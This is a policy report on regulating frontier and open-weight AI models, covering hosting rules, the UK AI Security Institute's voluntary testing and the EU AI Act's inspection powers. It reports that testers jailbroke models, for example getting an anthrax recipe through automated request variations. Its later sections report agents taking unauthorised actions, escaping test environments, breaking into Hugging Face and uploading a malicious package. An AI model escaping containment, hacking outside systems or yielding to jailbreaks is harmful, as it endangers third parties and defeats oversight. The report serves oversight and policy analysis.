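A purchasing ban protects the buyer from the model, but it doesn't protect anyone from other people who use the model. The chairmen's example is from South Korea, where intruders broke into several of the largest banks within days this autumn. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. American procurement rules would not have affected this attacker.

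### Rules for hosts

Hosting companies are easier to find than individual users, and many users need a host. Even compressed, GLM-5.3 takes up at least 217 gigabytes (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A government could require hosts to check who their customers are, screen requests or refuse to offer certain models. For screening, the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could put it in front of any open-weight model.

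Z.ai itself requires companies with revenue of more than $10 billion a year to pass a security review before selling access to GLM-5.3, and Z.ai decides what the review involves (noze's *GLM-5.3*). This rule covers the biggest cloud companies, which probably monitor their customers already, but not smaller hosts or companies that build the model into a finished product. It also has a Chinese developer reviewing the security of American cloud providers, which the US government is unlikely to welcome.

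A legal duty could also apply to smaller hosts, but only within the country that imposes it. It would be difficult to enforce against someone who rents servers and installs the model themselves, because the rental company does not normally see the requests sent to the model. It would not cover smaller models run on home computers. Hosting rules are therefore best at stopping people who want convenience, including many amateurs.

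### Rules for the developer before publication

A government that wants to influence a model's weights has to act before anyone downloads them. A developer can delay a release, as Z.ai did when it held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks, until 28 August. Axios reported that the company planned to use the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

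Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards were still easy to bypass a month later. The model card listed 410,074 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones made by others. Download counts include repeats, but even a small fraction of that number would make a recall hopeless. A delay before publication helps if software makers use it to repair flaws, or if somebody can still decide not to publish when it ends.

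AISI and CAISI had a similar opportunity in July, when they tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. NIST released the results four days before the date Moonshot had promised for the release, but neither the UK nor the US government had the power to change that date.

The European Union's AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The threshold measures computing rather than ability, so a capable model that was trained efficiently or heavily distilled could avoid these duties unless the European Commission designates it separately.

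The Act also allows the Commission to tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This could end access to a closed model within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model could do little more than take down its own page. People who adapt the model mostly escape the Act's duties for model developers, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat them as new developers only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. The House chairmen estimate that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing, which is far below that threshold, so people who make the model more dangerous in this way usually have no duty to assess it.

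China has the most direct authority over Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was considering controls on model weights and training data. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

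The exemption is sensible, since a licence cannot bring back a file that people worldwide already have. The effect on future models depends on how strictly officials license the first publication of new weights. Officials have reasons to be lenient, since the House committees point out that China's State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Chinese developers have gained that influence by giving models away. Preventing misuse is one of the ministry's stated aims, but Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that China's existing rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

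American rules have the same gap. The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight models yet, though in August the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them. Even a mandatory American test would bind a Chinese developer only if the developer wanted something from the United States, such as customers or cloud services.

### The argument over marginal risk

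Whether governments should restrict publication at all depends partly on what they compare its risks with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm people can do with an open-weight model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They said assessments should also account for existing defences and how easily defenders can adapt. They found that for most kinds of misuse there was too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent.

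That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, similarly recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It advised officials to collect evidence, compare it against warning signs chosen beforehand, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

Both positions were reasonable on the evidence of 2024, but the judgement about software flaws now looks wrong. There was still some room for doubt in July 2026, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench as a sign that people might be overestimating the threat. By September GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, and anyone could download it.

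Attackers can also misuse closed models, which lowers the marginal risk of publishing an open-weight one. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The marginal risk is still not zero, because xAI and Google can fix a jailbreak once they know of it. Assessors can also miss a rising danger if they compare each new open-weight model only with the last one, as could have happened in GPT-2's staged release.

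SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the industry should not publish models with dangerous abilities. Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence against this. When it investigated a break-in this summer, leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2. Such refusals would slow an attacker too, but the victim had less time to find a way round them. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, but a small company in an emergency may not have applied.

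The practical weakness of the 2024 advice to monitor is that finding a dangerous ability in a published model comes too late to affect the decision to publish it. Testing closed models can give an earlier warning. In February, a government could have tested Claude Opus 4.6 and measured roughly the hacking ability that became public with GLM-5.2 in June, then used the four months to prepare.

Preparation is also the only measure that works against people who ignore licences and live abroad. Open-weight developers can help. Z.ai reports that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers who will then have to fix the flaws, and a government could pay for that work regardless of which model found them.

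## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by invitation

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, but a government needs a law or the developer's invitation to examine a closed model before its release. Britain has no such law, but its AI Security Institute has tested most of the leading American models, several before their public release, because the developers agreed.

### Founding, staff and money

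In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak recalls that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile of the institute reprinted in The Star. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that year. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute.

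Peter Kyle, a later technology secretary, gave the institute its present name in February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better described the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, his government said it would move AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

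AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, according to AISI's *About* page. Its annual budget is about $89 million at this autumn's exchange rate, almost nine times what CAISI receives this year. The UK government promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

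Money helps explain why the companies take AISI seriously, though AISI cannot match their salaries. Staff below the senior level earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. Several of its leaders used to work for the developers it tests, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who led a team at OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining AISI. Sunak has since become an adviser to Anthropic. The official committee that reviewed his appointment found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the role, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*.

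### What developers let it see

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill. In return, AISI tells the developer how its safeguards failed, and the developer tries to repair them and reports back. When the New York Times visited in May, four AISI specialists were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, so they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the request until it gave them a recipe. On another occasion they needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest model. AISI has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested.

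Black-box access is enough for most of this work. For some tests, AISI also gets a version that has no safeguards and is unavailable to ordinary customers, as it did with Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is less clear how much developers reveal about their methods. The New York Times found that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their best models, while AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their general approach but withhold the details.

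The website does not give a usual length of access either, and ministers have been unwilling to discuss individual models. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another minister later told the House of Lords that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, but "engaged with" could mean anything from a phone call to weeks of testing.

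AISI evaluated more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* gives a lower and probably older count of 16 models, only three of which AISI had tested before launch. Many of AISI's tests must therefore have come after release.

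### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. Six days later, AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes tests on separate hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a whole network.

The separate tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden data, the flag. On the harder two of the four difficulty levels, AISI averaged each model's results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

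Because this kind of challenge tests only one skill at a time, AISI also used The Last Ones, its 32-step range. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview's attempts were uneven. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Mythos Preview's main advantage was that it occasionally completed every step, which may be all an attacker needs if attempts are cheap and nobody notices the failures.

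AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Like the later ranges, this one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it also lacked the usual defensive software. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, which a bank would have wanted to know, and it had no range to test this on. It said it would build such ranges, and that work produced the harder ones on which it later compared Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

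Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the equipment. The caution was justified, as a government relying on the April results alone would have been out of date within five weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

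The April scores were also a lower bound on Mythos Preview's ability, because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. In July, AISI gave a general warning about low-budget tests, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model, so the evaluation did not influence that decision. It was useful as a second opinion, because sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. AISI's figures gave the British government evidence from its own staff while the claims were still being debated. On 15 April, two days after AISI published the figures, two ministers warned business leaders in a letter that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require a small number of highly skilled criminals (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The Bank of England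 was also due to discuss Mythos with the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

### How AISI lost its early access and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access, although comparable American organisations did have access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was the first developer to withhold a major model from the institute before launch.

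Anthropic never explained the decision directly. In its announcement, the company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that one of the two access schemes, the one for life scientists, was developed with the US government. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to suit the Trump administration.

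The British government publicly played down the matter. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. When asked about the report in the Commons on 9 September, Burnham said that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

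The reason became clearer two weeks later, when Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

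The security argument has some force. A model that is good at finding flaws will find them in American systems too, and AISI works closely with Britain's national security agencies. Washington might not want even a friendly government to see those flaws first. The claim about a settled policy is harder to accept. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of the same month, so either American officials had finished with that model first or they applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

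The White House's request reportedly also applied to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters article, describes this as part of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety, though the administration did not immediately comment. Narayan confirmed the next day that early access would continue. He had reportedly lobbied for the change, and he partly credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. It also reports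 that when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Seventeen days passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, which is short compared with the four to seven months that AISI thinks open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. But Anthropic and OpenAI released at least six models in the first 22 days of September, and once a model is released, AISI has lost the chance to test it beforehand.

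### Candour and dependence

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point to what developers tell AISI and how quickly they act on its findings. A company that sees the tester as free expert help has reason to show it an unfinished model with known weaknesses, and would have less reason if the tester could fine it for those weaknesses. Narayan told MPs in March that AISI had found many vulnerabilities in the developers' models.

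AISI has also published unfavourable findings about companies that let it test their models. In August its testers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions in its lab. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions a post by the institute about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Within weeks, Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from AISI. The White House's request is a better explanation for this than retaliation, particularly as Anthropic's own announcement referred to the US government.

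It is hard to go further than that because AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. If it finds a dangerous gap, the public may never learn about it or whether the developer closed it. Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request to meet, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

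The autumn dispute showed that AISI depends on Washington as well as on the companies. Miles Brundage, who has argued for independent audits of developers, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. By his reasoning, the Americans also lose something when AISI is shut out. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset and to see foreign testing bodies as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He wrote that any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious".

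Two years may be too pessimistic, given that access returned in under three weeks. Still, AISI would be sensible to do more work that needs nobody's permission. It can test open-weight models whenever it likes and closed ones through the public API after release, though that is later than it would want and the safeguards will be on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help British AI-testing firms become trusted suppliers, for instance by helping to set the standard they must meet to evaluate models for critical infrastructure. They also want it to research ways to verify what AI developers are doing and to trace the actions of AI agents. AISI also wrote Inspect, free testing software that no developer can withdraw and that some other countries' institutes already use.

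### Whether to put testing into law

After the Mythos 5.1 episode, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. British ministers have considered the idea several times without adopting it. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government by stressing the institute's commitment to scientific research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

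A year later Narayan (2026) sounded more open to legislation, saying in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that "We will legislate wherever necessary," though he added that the government would not look to law alone. He argued that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison also shows a weakness in the present arrangement, because the four inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no such right despite having far more inspectors.

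In late November, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. He wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency.

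A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring frontier AI tests. He told the BBC that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to technology made elsewhere if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Reynolds's fear is reasonable, since Washington had already temporarily cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models in June. But it is a better argument against unusual new demands than against a law requiring what most leading companies already do. A duty modelled on AISI's present tests would place little extra burden on OpenAI or Google. It would also cover developers that prefer not to take part, and Parliament would no longer have to ask which developers those are.

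Such a law would have been less useful in September. Britain could require testing before a company sells a model to British customers, but Anthropic was not offering them Mythos 5.1. If British law required a company to share a model and the American government asked it to hold the model back, the company would probably do as Washington asked and delay or cancel its British launch.

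## The European Union: from no access to legal powers of inspection

Britain could test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 although no British law entitled it to. The European Union had passed the AI Act in 2024, but no EU authority had access to the model when Anthropic announced it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing a later Mythos model only in September. By then the European Commission could legally demand access to such models, but ENISA got its access by negotiation.

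### Five months of talks

By mid-May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos Preview without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 6 May a European Parliament committee held a hearing on the model's risks. Anthropic declined to attend, saying the invitation had come at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that her staff had analysed the model and found "significant capabilities", LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Since her staff had never used the model, they must have relied on published material and what Anthropic told them.

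Without being asked, OpenAI offered the Commission access that month to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, made the offer in writing. The Commission welcomed it but had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would use the model. When reporters asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether it had ever formally requested Mythos Preview, he avoided the question.

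Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic offered ENISA access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

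While they were negotiating, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of release.

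ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. If ENISA's version still has them, its tests may underestimate the model's capabilities because they partly measure refusals.

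### Why Europe had to wait

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic chose its partners and had no obligation to include a European authority. OpenAI made the opposite choice under the same European law. It also had a commercial reason, since a rival's refusal gave it a chance to look more cooperative.

American influence explains part of the delay, though probably not its start. AISI had access in April, so the US government was not then keeping the model from every ally. The June order came after Anthropic's offer to ENISA and lasted at most three weeks, while about fifteen weeks passed between the offer and the confirmed tests. The restriction of access to approved American organisations may have delayed ENISA for longer than the order did.

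Security was also an obstacle, since outsiders had reportedly already used Mythos Preview without permission. In May, Regnier could not say in detail how the Commission would protect a model it received. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the priority in June was a framework for "secure access". The Commission and ENISA are building a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but do not expect to finish it until the end of 2026.

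Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish cybersecurity company, put most of the blame for the exclusion on Europe in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). She called it a rational response to a decade of misguided regulation, Europe's lack of AI expertise and Washington's declining trust in its allies. In her account, companies can cite European regulation as a reason to restrict Europe's access, and Washington can cite national security as a reason to keep it restricted. She wants the EU to build a secure testing facility and to let regulators examine sensitive models without disclosing the results widely.

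Her point about expertise is stronger than her point about regulation. Britain had spent more than two years building a testing body that companies and security agencies were used to working with, and the EU had nothing equivalent. But fear of the AI Act did not stop OpenAI from offering a model. Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code for developers, and it was withholding Mythos Preview from the general public everywhere.

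Some European officials doubted that the lack of access was so serious. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, urged governments not to neglect basic security. Six of the 27 member states had still not written the EU's main cybersecurity directive into national law. A hospital that ignores ordinary security updates would gain little from ENISA's access to Mythos. But with access, ENISA could have used those months to find out which European systems were most exposed.

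### A law that begins at the market

In April, the Commission could not have forced developers to comply with the AI Act. Their duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

The duties also may not have covered Mythos Preview. Most of them apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer can therefore finish a model, use it internally and share it with partners outside the EU before the main duties apply.

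In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS had little doubt that Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to count as a model with systemic risk, the category with the strictest duties. But it thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exception for research and testing. That exception does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and CMS thought Glasswing probably did not count as such a test. That reading is debatable, because Mozilla used the model to repair a browser that many Europeans have on their computers. CMS was also unsure whether the Act would apply if somebody outside the EU used a model blocked in Europe to attack European systems.

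The Commission can know that a model exists well before it can be sure it has the right to examine it. A developer has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will be among the most advanced, and the Commission has held technical discussions with such developers since 2025, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. Developers that signed the voluntary code must also complete a full risk assessment two weeks before placing a model on the EU market.

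Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92, which creates the power to evaluate models, does not say this, and the exclusion for research models makes it doubtful. This matters because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released only about five months after Mythos 5. If a developer keeps a model in restricted release outside Europe for that long, an open-weight model of similar ability could be public before the EU has a clear right to inspect the original.

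### The powers since August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. The powers apply to any company, wherever it is based, that offers such a model in the EU.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, and request access to it |
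| 93 | Request corrective measures, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. CMS notes that the Commission can also fine a company for failing to give it access for an evaluation.

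If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to stop a release, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no rule. The Commission is also least likely to have the evidence it needs before anybody outside the company has tested the model.

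### How an evaluation works

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. If the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, the AI Office may check whether a developer complies with the Act. It may also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

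To request access to a model, the European Commission must tell the developer its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the possible fines. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can request the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, besides API access. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while using it, and may request every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

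On paper this is full white-box access, well beyond what AISI gets by invitation. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity. These rules are useful because a slow or restricted connection could make a long test, such as a cyber range, impractical.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see the test questions and train its model on them. But without logs, the developer might not notice if somebody stole the Commission's credentials. An evaluator with access to the weights would have to protect them at least as well as the developer does.

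The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. This is probably sensible, because organisations that got access through agreements with developers have much of the experience in testing closed models, and a strict ban would leave few candidates. The developer can object to an expert, and experts must keep what they learn confidential.

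If an evaluation leads to proceedings for a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The developer can also see the documents on which the findings are based, with other parties' secrets removed. These steps protect companies against arbitrary decisions, but they make a fine a slow remedy for a model that may be out of date within months.

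### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Most developers of the largest models try to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks them to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model with systemic risk. They may skip the independent testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluators. The chapter also asks them to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards.

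The Code makes outside testing more routine than it was in 2019, when OpenAI picked four partners for GPT-2, but the developer still chooses the evaluators and judges whether they are qualified. The Code does not entitle AISI, ENISA or any other particular body to early access.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone is not enough, because developers also decide what counts as a good evaluation. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refuses a task in a capability test, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but it can make the model seem more capable than it is, and another developer could count refusals as failures. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a common list of such decisions and require each developer to explain its choices. The list would make results easier to compare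 across companies, and the AI Office could draft a first version from public documents.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and considers the requests more demanding than the title "Simple request for information" suggests.

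Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but she told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked the recipients how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

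These are good questions for a regulator that cannot see inside the companies, but the answers are still the companies' own descriptions of what they do. The Commission would have to compare them with other evidence, some of which could come from the whistleblower channel it has opened.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* asked whether the AI Office would use information requests routinely or save them for exceptional cases. The number of requests in the first month suggests routine use. The AI Office is poorly equipped to run evaluations, which take more people than information requests.

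Press reports give different staff numbers for the AI Office because the numbers cover different groups. The office has more than 125 employees in six units, according to its European Commission web page, but many of them work on research or on promoting AI. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together account for the 71 people mentioned in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these two units during 2027.

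That would bring them to about 111. Lawfare reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare also notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to help. AISI already has more than 100 technical staff, and it does not have to answer complaints, check copyright policies or prepare cases for court.

### Agents that broke out of tests

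In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software that programmers download.

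By October the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

A developer could argue that testing is part of research and that the Act excludes research on models not yet on the market. This argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company has used, and weaker for one that customers in the EU can already buy, because the developer must then keep assessing and reducing the model's risks, and an escape is evidence about those risks. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI would struggle to claim that the Act did not apply to the model at all.

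The research exception also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase does not fit these incidents well, because the developers meant to keep the tests away from real systems. But it would be odd if a company had more duties when it deliberately tested a model on the internet than when it let one out by mistake. If the Commission or a court accepts the narrower reading, the EU could question a developer about the escape of a model it already sells but not about the same behaviour in its unreleased successor.

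### Whether the EU has inspected a model

No Article 92 evaluation is known to have taken place by early December 2026, but the Commission could have started one confidentially, because Article 92 does not require it to announce evaluations. A short delay would be normal for an evaluation of compliance, because the AI Office must first find the developer's information insufficient. That condition does not apply to evaluations of systemic risk, so the AI Office could have opened one for a model on the EU market at any time since August.

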